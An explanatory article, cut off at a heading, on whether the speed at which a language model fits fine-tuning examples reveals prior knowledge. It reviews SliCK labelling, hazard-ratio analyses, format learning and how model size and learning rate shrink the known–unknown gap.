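# How model size, repeated training and learning rate shrink the speed difference between learning known and unknown examples

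## What the speed of fine-tuning is supposed to reveal

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a fairly small set of chosen examples, after the much longer pretraining in which the model learned to predict text. Developers use it to make a model answer questions, follow instructions or handle a special subject. Some of the examples will agree with what the model learned in pretraining, and others will contain something new. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) give an example of each, which they tested on Google's PaLM 2-S before fine-tuning it. The training answer to "Who founded Science of Mind?" is "Ernest Holmes", which the model already gave as its most likely answer. The training answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is "Hubbard County", which the model never gave. It produced answers such as Louisiana, New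 Mexico, Washington and Texas instead.

Fine-tuning needs to change little for the Holmes question because the model already ranks the right name first. The early rounds of training mostly teach it to reply with a bare answer. For the Benedict question, training has to raise the probability of "Hubbard County" from very low to above that of Louisiana and every other candidate, and the other training examples are unlikely to help. With enough training the model fits both examples, meaning it gives the training answer as its most likely output. It usually fits the Benedict example later, as Gekhman and colleagues found for new facts in general.

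An example is *known* if the model can produce its correct answer, at least sometimes, before fine-tuning. It is *unknown* if the correct answer never appears when researchers sample the model, which means drawing answers at random according to the probabilities the model gives them. Some known examples look unknown if researchers check only the model's most likely answers. Asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, PaLM 2-S gave "film director" and "actor" as its most likely answers, but the correct answer, "journalist", appeared among the sampled ones. Knowledge that is in the model's weights but doesn't show in its single most likely answer is called *latent knowledge*.

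The *fitting gap* is the difference in how soon a model fits known and unknown examples. When a model fits an example quickly, some researchers infer that it probably held the answer already and that fine-tuning only brought it out. The reliability of this inference depends a good deal on the model's size, the learning rate and the amount of repeated training.

### What happens in training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training penalizes it more when the training answer has a lower probability. The penalty, called the loss, is $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is about 0.15 bits for an answer with probability 0.9 and about 10 bits for an answer with probability one in a thousand.

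A *gradient update* works out, for each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), which direction of change would lower the loss on a small batch of examples, and moves all the weights that way at once:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss on the batch and $\eta$ for the *learning rate*. The same example changes the weights more when the learning rate is higher.

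An *epoch* is one full pass through the training set. An *exposure* is one update that includes a given example or a paraphrase of it. The two counts can differ widely. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained a model on the identifier codes of 800 medical terms (ataxia is HP:0001251), with five differently worded prompts for each term. Each epoch therefore had 4,000 training items, or 125 updates at 32 items per batch. Up to five of those updates included any given term, so 20 epochs gave each term up to 100 exposures.

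*Full fine-tuning* updates all the model's weights. *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains small added matrices. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted one multiplies by

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and the rank $r$ is the narrow dimension that they share. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a rank of 64. For a square matrix 4,096 wide, that leaves about 524,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million.

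*Memorization* means that a model fits an example by storing its particular answer, without getting better at examples outside the training set. (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi use the word more loosely, for any improvement on facts in the training set.) Learning an isolated fact, such as the location of Benedict, may not help with any other example, so memorization is enough in that case. It is a concern when the training set is supposed to teach or draw out something general.

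### Elicitation and new learning

*Elicitation* is training that makes a model's existing knowledge or ability show in its output, while new learning adds something the model lacked. Both can raise a test score, and both can start from the same score, because a test given before training may not distinguish a dormant ability from an absent one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* and explain why it matters for safety. Bringing out a dormant ability may take very little data and computing power, so people with few resources could do it. Having to teach a model the ability is a higher and more predictable barrier. *Bits That Count* similarly argues that a model with a dangerous skill that the right prompt has not yet brought out poses a different risk from a model without the skill. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij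 and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release, which is a problem for any regulator who relied on an evaluation done before release.

The boundary between the two is harder to draw than the words suggest. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from a formula for training that keeps a model close to its starting point:

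$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left[-E(x,y)/\beta\right]$$

The trained model's probability $q$ for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the starting probability $p_0$ multiplied by a factor. The factor is large for answers that the training signal favours (those with low "energy" $E$), and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. This kind of training therefore reweights answers that the original model could already produce. A language model gives practically every string of words some probability above zero, so $p_0 = 0$ is not a useful limit for elicitation. Li and Liu instead set the limit at what a model can *practically* produce with a finite amount of sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. Elicitation makes answers inside the accessible support more reliable, and what they call capability creation extends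 it.

On that account, the Holmes answer is in what Li and Liu call a basin, where ordinary sampling finds it every time, and the McGrew answer is in a tail, where finding it takes repeated tries. Gekhman and colleagues' sampling did not find the Benedict answer, though more sampling might, if only by luck. "Unknown" therefore always means not found within some number of attempts, and the difference between latent knowledge and no knowledge is one of degree. The same loss function can reinforce an old answer or add a new one, and Li and Liu warn that neither the training method nor a rise in the score shows which has happened.

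The distinction carries the most weight in *weak-to-strong* training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised it as a model of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. A small model stands in for the people. The researchers fine-tune it on correct answers, use it to label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included, and then fine-tune a much stronger model on those labels. They also fine-tune the strong model on correct answers, to get a ceiling. Their score is the performance gap recovered:

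$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Research on this problem continues, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that ran their own experiments to improve this score.

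The strong model can lower its loss on the weak labels by copying the weak model, errors included. Burns and colleagues hope that the weak labels will instead elicit what the strong model already knows. If pretraining has given the strong model a good representation of the task, the weak model does not have to teach it anything new, and the strong model can be right where the weak model was wrong. If the strong model also fits labels that agree with its own knowledge sooner than it fits the weak model's mistakes, then *early stopping* (ending the training when accuracy on held-out data is highest) could stop it after its knowledge has been elicited but before it copies the mistakes.

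A strong model's lead over its teacher does not prove that elicitation took place. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student can outperform its teacher even when the two have the same capacity and training rule, given a suitable number of teacher-labelled examples. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that elicitation occurs in a simplified two-layer network. Their strong model starts with the small region of its internal space that contains the relevant feature, but not the feature's exact direction, which it finds by training on weak labels. This explains how elicitation could work once the prior knowledge is in place, but the theorem assumes that knowledge, and whether a real model has it is what is in dispute.

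Sorting examples into known and unknown also has practical uses. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a method in which the strong model predicts whether it can answer each question correctly. If it predicts that it can, it trains on its own answer; otherwise, it trains on the weak label. If the method misclassified unknown questions as known, the model would train on its own errors.

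### The argument from speed

Fitting speed is attractive as evidence because it costs almost nothing. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can log which examples it has fitted after each epoch. The argument from that log to a claim about prior knowledge runs as follows:

1. Known examples need less change to the model than unknown ones.
2. Less change takes fewer exposures.
3. The model fitted these examples in few exposures.
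4. So these were probably known examples.

Premise 1 has a good basis in the loss. Donoway and colleagues treat the loss as the number of bits one party would have to send another to convey the training answer, if both had the same copy of the model. The better the model already predicts the answer, the fewer bits are needed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly proposes the number of weights that training has to change as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching.

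The argument for premise 2 is different. Suppose a model could reply to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", with "A simple addition problem" or with "2 × 2". A single training example may be enough to show which style of reply the task calls for, and that helps with every later question. The model could already do the arithmetic, and the example only selected that ability. This argument is persuasive for skills and formats, where many examples share one rule, but much less so for separate facts. No number of examples about other towns will reveal that Benedict is in Hubbard County, so how fast a model fits an isolated fact must depend on that fact's starting probability and on how far each exposure moves it.

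The step from 3 to 4 requires an unlisted premise, that models learn unknown examples slowly. Premises 1 and 2 imply only that models learn known examples quickly, so an example learned quickly could still be unknown. Gekhman and colleagues could check the missing premise because they sorted their examples before training and then tracked the speeds, but anyone who infers knowledge from speed has to assume it.

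A small calculation shows how the assumption can fail while premises 1 and 2 stay roughly true. Suppose the model divides its probability between the training answer and one wrong answer, and measure the distance between them in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities). To a first approximation, each exposure moves the log-odds towards the training answer by

$$\eta k (1-p)$$

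where $p$ is the training answer's current probability, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k$ measures how strongly the trainable weights bear on this particular answer. Let a known example start at a probability of one in five and an unknown one at one in a thousand. With $\eta k = 0.5$, the model fits the known example after 5 exposures and the unknown one after 16, which is a gap that anyone would notice in a training log. With $\eta k = 7$ it fits each of them after a single exposure. The unknown example still needed five times as much change in log-odds. One exposure was simply enough to supply it, and the log would show two examples fitted at the same moment.

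This is a simplification, since in real networks $k$ changes during training and examples interfere with one another. But both quantities in the product depend on choices developers make. The learning rate is $\eta$, and a larger model may well have a larger $k$ because more of its weights can contribute to any one answer. Repeated epochs add more steps without changing the size of each one, so even slow examples eventually have time to catch up.

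The same point in the language of probability is that speed counts as evidence only through a *likelihood ratio*, meaning how many times more probable the observation is if the example was known than if it was unknown:

$$\frac{P(\text{fitted within } n \text{ exposures} \mid \text{known})}{P(\text{fitted within } n \text{ exposures} \mid \text{unknown})}$$

Suppose a model fits 90% of known examples within three exposures. If it fits 10% of the unknown ones in that time, the ratio is 9, and someone who began at even odds should be 90% confident that an example learned this fast was known. If it fits 75% of the unknown ones, and still 90% of the known ones, the ratio is 1.2 and the confidence should be about 55%, barely above the initial 50%.

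Research on machine unlearning, the attempt to remove particular training data from a finished model, also draws conclusions from learning speed. If a model quickly relearns what it was supposed to have lost, then perhaps it never lost it. But this research is more careful to compare the model with a control. *Fast-NTK* (2023) uses relearning time to measure how hard the removed knowledge is to recover, and compares it with that of a model retrained without the data. *UNO* (2025) likewise counts relearning as a sign of leftover information only when the unlearned model changes significantly more than a control does. The argument from speed needs this comparison because the control shows how fast a model learns the material when it has no prior knowledge of it.

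Fine-tuning studies seldom have a control model that never saw the facts at issue, because that would require pretraining a large language model a second time without them. Without such a control, "few exposures" has no fixed meaning. A threshold that separated known from unknown examples in a small model at a low learning rate may fail in a larger model, or in the same model with a higher learning rate or more repeated training, because unknown examples are then no longer slow to learn.

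## How the gap between known and unknown examples is measured

Researchers measure the gap by labeling each training example as known or unknown before fine-tuning, then recording when the model fits it. The labels depend on how thoroughly they test whether the model can already give the right answer, and the recorded times depend on how often they check the model during training. Two studies can therefore report different gaps for models that learn in much the same way.

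### Labelling the examples

Gekhman and colleagues took their examples from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions with short answers built from entries in the public database Wikidata. They used 12 kinds of fact, or relations, such as birthplaces, spouses, capitals and record labels. They removed questions with several correct answers, and the model had to answer without consulting any documents.

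Their model, PaLM 2-S, was a base model, meaning it had not been specifically trained to follow instructions. A base model may continue a bare question with almost anything, so they put four solved questions about the same relation before each new one. For instance, before asking what kind of work Ron Konopka does, they showed the model four other people's occupations (film director, actor, philosopher and politician). The choice of solved questions affects the answer, so they repeated every question with 10 different sets of four.

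With each of these 10 prompts, they collected one *greedy* answer, which takes the most likely next piece of text at every step, and 16 answers sampled at a *temperature* of 0.5. This came to 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the full dataset. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0 the model always gives the greedy answer, and at 1 it draws in proportion to its own probabilities.

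From the answers they estimated $P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$, the share of model $M$'s answers to question $q$ at temperature $T$ that exactly match the correct answer $a$. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), uses this share to define four categories:

| Category | Definition | Questions in the training pool |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = 1$ | 19,528 |
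| MaybeKnown | $0 < P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) < 1$ | 20,674 |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = 0$ and $P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0) > 0$ | 13,825 |
| Unknown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T \geq 0) = 0$ | 27,673 |

HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown examples all count as known. The capital of Toledo District is MaybeKnown because the model's greedy answer was correct (Punta Gorda) with some prompts and wrong (Belmopan) with others. Scott McGrew's occupation is WeaklyKnown because the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the 160 sampled answers.

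Gekhman and colleagues could check these labels only indirectly, because nobody has a list of what a language model knows. After fine-tuning, their models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, which suggests that SliCK had labelled few known facts as Unknown. That figure rose when they used fewer than 10 prompts for labelling. They also tried labelling questions by asking the model directly whether the correct answer was true. When the two methods labelled a similar share of questions unknown, the fine-tuned model got many more of the direct method's "unknown" questions right. Exact matching also causes some errors. Of 100 answers that failed to match, they judged 90 wrong, 6 paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 more specific or less specific than it.

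Lucky guesses are harder to rule out. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model which sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. That association may be weak for a question like "Which country is [a place] located in?", because the name alone narrows the options and the model has 170 attempts. SliCK labels 95% of those questions as known, compared with 47% of questions about birthplaces.

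Later studies separate known from unknown examples differently. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses three categories, HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and Unknown. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ran each question 20 times with three solved examples, and trained only on HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. Leaving out the middle categories makes the contrast clearer and should also make the gap larger, because the remaining examples differ most in how well the model knows them.

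Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi count their model as having latent knowledge of a medical term if at least one of 50 samples at temperature 1 contains the right code. SliCK draws 160 samples at temperature 0.5, and the difference in temperature matters more than the difference in count. Suppose the right answer is one word with a probability of 1% at temperature 1, and the only other possible answer has 99%. Fifty draws at temperature 1 will include the right answer about 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5 its probability drops to about 0.01%, and 160 draws will include it less than 2% of the time. SliCK's varied prompts may offset some of this drop, since one of them might raise the right answer's probability. Still, the same fact in the same model could count as known in one study and unknown in the other.

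### What PaLM 2-S fitted first

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights on 6,142 examples for 50 epochs, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128. Each epoch has 48 updates, and each example appears in one of them, so an epoch in this experiment is one exposure to each example.

They made several versions of the training set with different proportions of unknown examples, keeping the mix of relations the same for known and unknown examples in every version. Otherwise, many of the known examples would have been about countries and many of the unknown ones about birthplaces, and any difference in speed might have come from the kind of question. The training set has 6,142 examples because that is the most they could draw from any single category while keeping the number of questions per relation fixed.

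Accuracy on held-out development questions peaked between epochs 5 and 10, the point of early stopping. By then the model had fitted most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones, and this was true of every mixture they tried. By epoch 50 it had fitted all of both. Anyone who looked only at the finished model would have found no gap. (Runs with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower supported the study's conclusions.)

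A regression over all epochs and mixtures predicts test accuracy from the number of known and unknown examples the model has fitted so far, each as a share of the training set. The coefficients were +7.3 percentage points for known examples and −8.3 for unknown ones, and the regression accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. In a training set that is half unknown, fitting all the unknown examples should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In that mixture, measured accuracy also fell by 4.2 points between early stopping and epoch 50, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

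A regression like this can't establish the cause, because the number of unknown examples fitted grows with every epoch, along with any other effect of long training. But Gekhman and colleagues also trained on the same sets without the unknown examples, and the model then lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50. At early stopping, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference, perhaps because the model had hardly fitted any of them yet.

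They concluded that language models struggle to take in new facts through fine-tuning and mostly learn to use the knowledge they already have. Their data strongly support the claim that the model fit known examples before unknown ones, for one model under full fine-tuning. The evidence for "struggle" is weaker, because the model eventually learned every unknown example, and results from one model and one training method can't show whether 10 or 20 extra exposures is a lot in general.

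### The time it takes to learn the format

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion weights) and with Llama 3.1 8B. They used 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and 16 examples per batch. All three models followed the same two-stage pattern. In the smallest, accuracy on the known training facts became nearly perfect within one to two epochs. It learned the unknown facts later, about 95% of them by the end.

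Over the same one to two epochs, accuracy also rose to 93% on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training set. The model can't have learned those facts from the training examples, so it must have been learning how to answer. SliCK's labels come from prompts with solved examples that show the desired format, but Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model with only an instruction to answer the question, followed by the question. A model can therefore know a fact and still fail to give the expected answer when training begins.

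Unknown examples also teach the format. When Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on unknown examples alone, it answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at early stopping. Kaplan and colleagues found signs of format learning in a model's internal representations. They taught the model invented facts about either realistic place names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes, and measured how far its representations of other places moved. In the first epoch the shift was about 5% in both cases, which they attribute to learning the format. It grew further, to about 11%, only with the realistic names.

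For a HighlyKnown example, such as the Holmes question, the fitting time is mostly the time the model takes to learn the format. If such examples make up much of the known group, the fitting gap is the difference between the time to learn a new fact and the time to learn to give a bare answer. The gap is then less informative about facts that the model holds weakly, which are the ones of interest for detecting latent knowledge.

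Format learning also makes it risky to compare epochs across studies. The model learns the format from every update, whichever facts are in the batch. PaLM 2-S reached its best development accuracy after 5 to 10 epochs, which was 240 to 480 updates. Kaplan and colleagues' model peaked after one to two epochs, but with 16,000 examples in batches of 16, that was 1,000 to 2,000 updates. Their model was several times faster in epochs but slower in updates. The learning rates also differed, and Kaplan and colleagues had chosen theirs partly by how long the model took to learn unknown facts.

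### Facts that are unknown by construction

Researchers can control which facts a model knows by inventing the facts and training it on only some of them. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people and left out the other 1,000. Of the 2,000, they used half as known people in fine-tuning, after showing the model 50 rewordings of each biography, and kept the other half for testing. The 1,000 people left out are certain to be unknown to the model, so more sampling would not change their label.

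Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but decided against it. Most new facts that a model is trained on concern a subject already in its training data, such as a familiar person whose birthplace it hasn't learned. The model has no existing associations with an invented person. Giving a real person a false birthplace is no better, because the model may have already learned the true one, and training would then have to overwrite the old fact as well as add a new one.

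Dang and colleagues' design would suit a study of fitting speed very well, but they were studying hallucination and do not report fitting curves for known and unknown facts. They give training accuracy at two points. After 3 epochs of full fine-tuning, it was above 95% on questions about known people and about 50% on questions about unknown people. After 20 epochs, it was above 95% on the unknown people too. The model therefore reached 95% on the known people first, by epoch 3 at the latest, and on the unknown people somewhere between epochs 3 and 20. Reaching 95% on the unknown people could have taken barely longer than on the known people, or more than 10 times as long.

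### Timing facts one at a time

The most precise times come from Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA for 20 epochs and recorded the first epoch in which it gave the correct code for each of 800 medical terms. Codes have an advantage over countries as test material because they are very hard to guess, so a correct code in a sample is unlikely to be luck. The full list has 18,961 entries, and a model that picked at random from the real codes would find the right one in 50 tries only about 0.3% of the time.

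The comparison leaves out 22 terms for which the model already gave the right code, since they have no learning time. It compares terms with latent knowledge, whose code appeared only in the samples, with terms without it, whose code never appeared. These groups are close to SliCK's WeaklyKnown and Unknown categories. The mean time to acquisition was 2.9 epochs with latent knowledge and 11.4 epochs without it. Learning peaked at 21.1% of the group per epoch in epoch 2 for terms with latent knowledge, and at 9.7% per epoch in epoch 4 for terms without it.

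Learning time also depended on the strength of the latent knowledge. The mean was 1.0 epochs when at least 10% of the samples were correct, and 3.4 epochs when the share was lower but above zero. Because the log has only one check per epoch, it can't show times much shorter than 1.0.

Several features of the design affect these numbers:

- At up to five exposures per epoch, 2.9 and 11.4 epochs correspond to as many as 14 and 57 exposures. An epoch in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment gave each example one.
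- The learning rate started at $10^{-5}$ and followed a cosine schedule, which lowers it as training goes on. Later epochs moved the weights less, and this would stretch the times of slow facts. Gekhman and colleagues kept their learning rate fixed.
- About 30% of the terms without latent knowledge were still unlearned at epoch 20. The usual survival calculation counts such terms only up to the last epoch, which would make 11.4 an underestimate.
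- A term counted as acquired from the first correct answer, even if the model later lost it. Gekhman and colleagues counted what the model got right at each epoch.

The group means and the overall mean of 10.8 epochs together imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 7% of the terms, or roughly 55. At its peak, the model learned about 70 of the other terms in a single epoch, more than the total number it had latent knowledge of. So although the gap between the averages is large and highly significant, a term learned in epoch 4 was still much more likely to be one the model hadn't known.

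### What the hazard ratio measures

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also summarize the gap as a *hazard ratio*, a measure that medical researchers use to compare how soon patients in two groups recover or die. The hazard at a given epoch is the rate at which the model is learning the facts it has not yet learned. Their Cox model, the standard tool for this, takes the form

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3 + \beta_4 x_4}$$

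where $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate at epoch $t$. One of the $x$ values is 1 if the model has latent knowledge of the term and 0 if it doesn't. The others measure how common the term and its code are in medical articles, and how many disease annotations the term has. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge is $e^{\beta}$, the factor by which it multiplies the rate of learning when the other measures are equal.

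The paper gives this ratio as 2.6 in its abstract and 2.72 in its table of results. The difference is small compared with the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.98 to 3.73. At a ratio of 2.72, a model that learns 4% of the remaining facts without latent knowledge in an epoch learns roughly 11% of the remaining facts with latent knowledge. The effect compounds over epochs, so if the ratio held throughout training, only about 15% of the facts with latent knowledge would still be unlearned when half of those without it were, since $0.5^{2.72} \approx 0.15$.

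But statistical tests showed that the hazard ratio changed over the epochs, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi describe the published figure as an average over the training period. The learning curves suggest a reason, since the model had practically stopped acquiring terms with latent knowledge by epoch 10 but went on learning the others until epoch 20. Because the advantage was concentrated in the early epochs, a shorter or longer run of the same experiment could well have produced a different ratio.

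The same experiment gives a ratio of 3.9 between the mean times, 2.2 between the peak speeds and 2.6 or 2.7 between the hazards, all of them valid. Unlike the ratio of mean times, the hazard ratio adjusts for each term's popularity, and the model is probably more likely to have latent knowledge of popular terms and to learn them easily. The peak speeds come from a smoothed curve, and smoothing flattens a sharp early rise more than a gentle one.

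Latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of speed by hazard ratio, but its ratio is not directly comparable with those of the other predictors. Its ratio of 2.72 is the whole effect of having latent knowledge, whereas the ratio of 2.42 for disease annotations is the effect of one standard deviation. A difference of two standard deviations in annotations gives a hazard ratio of $2.42^2$, or about 5.9. A model may therefore learn a term quickly because the term is well documented, even when 50 samples reveal no knowledge of its code. Perhaps annotation counts pick up traces of knowledge too faint for the samples to show, but the data are not enough to tell.

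### Difference, ratio and resolution

When a study reports that the gap has shrunk, it may mean that the difference in time fell, that the ratio fell, or that the log became too coarse to show either. A simple formula helps to separate these. It is only an illustration, and none of the studies above uses it:

$$T = c + \frac{D}{g}$$

$T$ is the time a model takes to fit an example. $D$ is the amount of change the example needs, which is larger for unknown examples. The gain $g$ is the amount of change each exposure produces. $D/g$ is measured in epochs to match the times above, with a fixed number of exposures per epoch. The constant $c$ is the time needed to learn the answer format, which known and unknown examples share.

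The starting times in this example are 2.9 and 11.4 epochs, and we assume at first that the format takes no time to learn, so $c = 0$. A twelvefold increase in the gain shortens these times to 0.24 and 0.95 epochs. The difference falls from 8.5 epochs to 0.7, but the ratio is still 3.9. A researcher who checks the model at the end of each epoch will find that it fitted both examples in epoch 1 and will see no gap.

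If half an epoch of each starting time went to learning the format, so that $c = 0.5$, the parts that depend on the gain are 2.4 and 10.9 epochs. A twelvefold gain cuts these parts to 0.20 and 0.91 but does not change the half epoch, so the times become 0.70 and 1.41. This time the ratio between them also falls, to about 2.

| Gain | $c$ (epochs) | Time, known | Time, unknown | Difference | Ratio | Epochs recorded |
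|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0 | 2.90 | 11.40 | 8.50 | 3.9 | 3 and 12 |
| ×4 | 0 | 0.73 | 2.85 | 2.13 | 3.9 | 1 and 3 |
| ×12 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 1 and 1 |
| ×1 | 0.5 | 2.90 | 11.40 | 8.50 | 3.9 | 3 and 12 |
| ×4 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 3.23 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 2 and 4 |
| ×12 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 1 and 2 |
| ×48 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 1 and 1 |

The difference between the two learning times is $(D_{\text{unknown}} - D_{\text{known}})/g$. The format cost cancels out, so the difference depends only on the gain and on how much more change the unknown example needs. The ratio of the times doesn't depend on the gain if there is no format cost. If there is one, the ratio moves towards 1 as the gain rises, because the shared half epoch makes up a larger share of both times. The recorded epochs also depend on the schedule of checks, and rounding can make the gap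 look larger or smaller than it is. For example, with a fourfold gain and no format cost, a true difference of 2.1 epochs and a true ratio of 3.9 are recorded as epochs 1 and 3, which give a difference of 2 and a ratio of 3.

A smaller difference in learning time matters little if the ratio between known and unknown examples stays the same and the threshold is adjusted to match. A threshold of three epochs separates examples fitted in 2.9 epochs from those fitted in 11.4, but if both are learned twelve times faster, the equivalent threshold is a quarter of an epoch. Researchers would have to recalculate the threshold for each model and training set-up, using examples already identified as known or unknown.

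If a ratio has fallen because of the time $c$ spent learning the format, researchers could in principle correct it by training the model briefly on other questions in the same format before they start measuring. Kaplan and colleagues trained their model for one such epoch on known facts, though they did so to prepare a reference copy that would keep later training from drifting. Researchers could instead estimate $c$ and subtract it, but this gets less reliable as the gain rises. With the original times, an error of 0.1 epochs in $c$ puts the corrected ratio between 4.4 and 4.7. After a twelvefold gain, the same error puts it between 3.4 and 8.1.

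More frequent checks can detect differences that infrequent checks miss, but only down to a single exposure. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's design, which has five paraphrases per epoch, 0.24 and 0.95 epochs would be about one and five exposures, and checking after every update could distinguish them. In Gekhman and colleagues' design, an epoch is a single exposure, so if the model fits both a known and an unknown example after one exposure, no schedule of checks will separate them.

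## Larger models memorize in fewer exposures

During pretraining, larger language models need fewer exposures than smaller ones to memorize the same text. If fine-tuning works the same way, a larger model should fit unknown examples sooner, leaving fewer epochs between learning the known examples and learning the unknown ones. The pretraining result is well supported, but extending it to fine-tuning is an inference, and the closest fine-tuning data show no such effect.

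### Memorizing text from scratch

The first systematic evidence comes from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion weights, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with about 103 million tokens (words or parts of words). The models started from scratch, so they had no prior knowledge. During training, the researchers tracked $M(f)$, the share of positions in the training text at which the model $f$ gives the correct next token as its most likely one. Their measure of speed is

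$$T(N,\tau) = \text{the fewest exposures to each example after which } M(f) \geq \tau$$

for a model with $N$ weights and a threshold $\tau$. It resembles a fitting time, but for a share of a whole text instead of a single example.

Model size affected $T$ more at higher thresholds. $T$ fell with every increase in size at $\tau = 0.9$, but size made almost no difference at $\tau = 0.4$ because every model reached that threshold within a few epochs.

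The interval between these thresholds is roughly analogous to the fitting gap. A model gets the easy tokens right first and has to learn harder ones to go from 40% to 90%. Larger models reached 40% at about the same time as smaller ones but reached 90% sooner, so they had a shorter interval between the easy tokens and the hard ones. The analogy is limited because "easy" here means easy to predict from the surrounding text, not already known, as none of the models knew anything when training began.

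Larger learning rates can't explain the result. Developers usually train larger models at lower rates, and Tirumala and colleagues did too, using $6 \times 10^{-4}$ for the smallest model and $1 \times 10^{-4}$ for the largest. When they trained several sizes at the same learning rate, the larger models still reached 90% in fewer exposures.

Overfitting doesn't fully explain it either. They found that larger models had generally memorized a larger share of the training text before overfitting began, which they dated to the first epoch in which the model got worse at predicting validation text. PaLM 2-S had fitted few unknown examples by the early-stopping point, so a larger model might have fitted more by then. However, $M(f)$ counts every correct prediction, including those the model would have made without seeing the passage. Larger models are better at predicting text in general, which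 may account for part of their lead.

The one exception was in masked language modelling, in which a model fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. With 15% of WikiText-103 hidden, larger models were slower to reach thresholds up to $\tau = 0.6$ but faster to reach those from $\tau = 0.7$, so the interval between low and high thresholds was still shorter for them. On a much bigger dataset of 39 billion tokens, larger models needed fewer updates at every threshold tested. The exception has little bearing on the fitting-gap studies, whose models all predict the next token.

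Very small models may fail to memorize their training examples. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained tiny networks on 50 statements about capital cities. A network with about 1,900 weights recalled only 8.2% of them after 30,000 updates, while one with about 6,200 weights learned them all. The models people fine-tune are far larger than either network, so their size affects how fast they memorize.

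### Larger steps or less forgetting

Tirumala and colleagues did not settle why larger models memorize faster. A larger model might learn more from each exposure, or it might forget less between exposures.

There is some evidence that larger models also forget less. When models trained once on a batch of new text and then returned to the ordinary training data, their accuracy on the new text dropped quickly and then settled at a level that was higher in larger models. Again, larger models' greater general skill at prediction could account for part of the difference.

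Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, isolated the effect in simple networks that learned 32 tasks at once. They withheld a rare task for as many as 1,280 updates at a time, then showed it to the network in a single batch. Narrow networks learned a little of the task from each of these batches and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept what they had learned and added to it. They propose that a wide network has room to learn the common tasks almost completely, after which those tasks produce only weak updates that do little to overwrite the rare one. They also pretrained a series of language models, from 4 million to 4 billion weights, on text with new tasks mixed in, and found less interference between tasks in the larger models.

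If larger models memorize in fewer exposures mainly because they forget less, the benefit of size in fine-tuning should depend on the number of updates between exposures to the same example. That number was about 48 in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment and about 1,000 in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, so a larger model might have a clear advantage in one and almost none in the other.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

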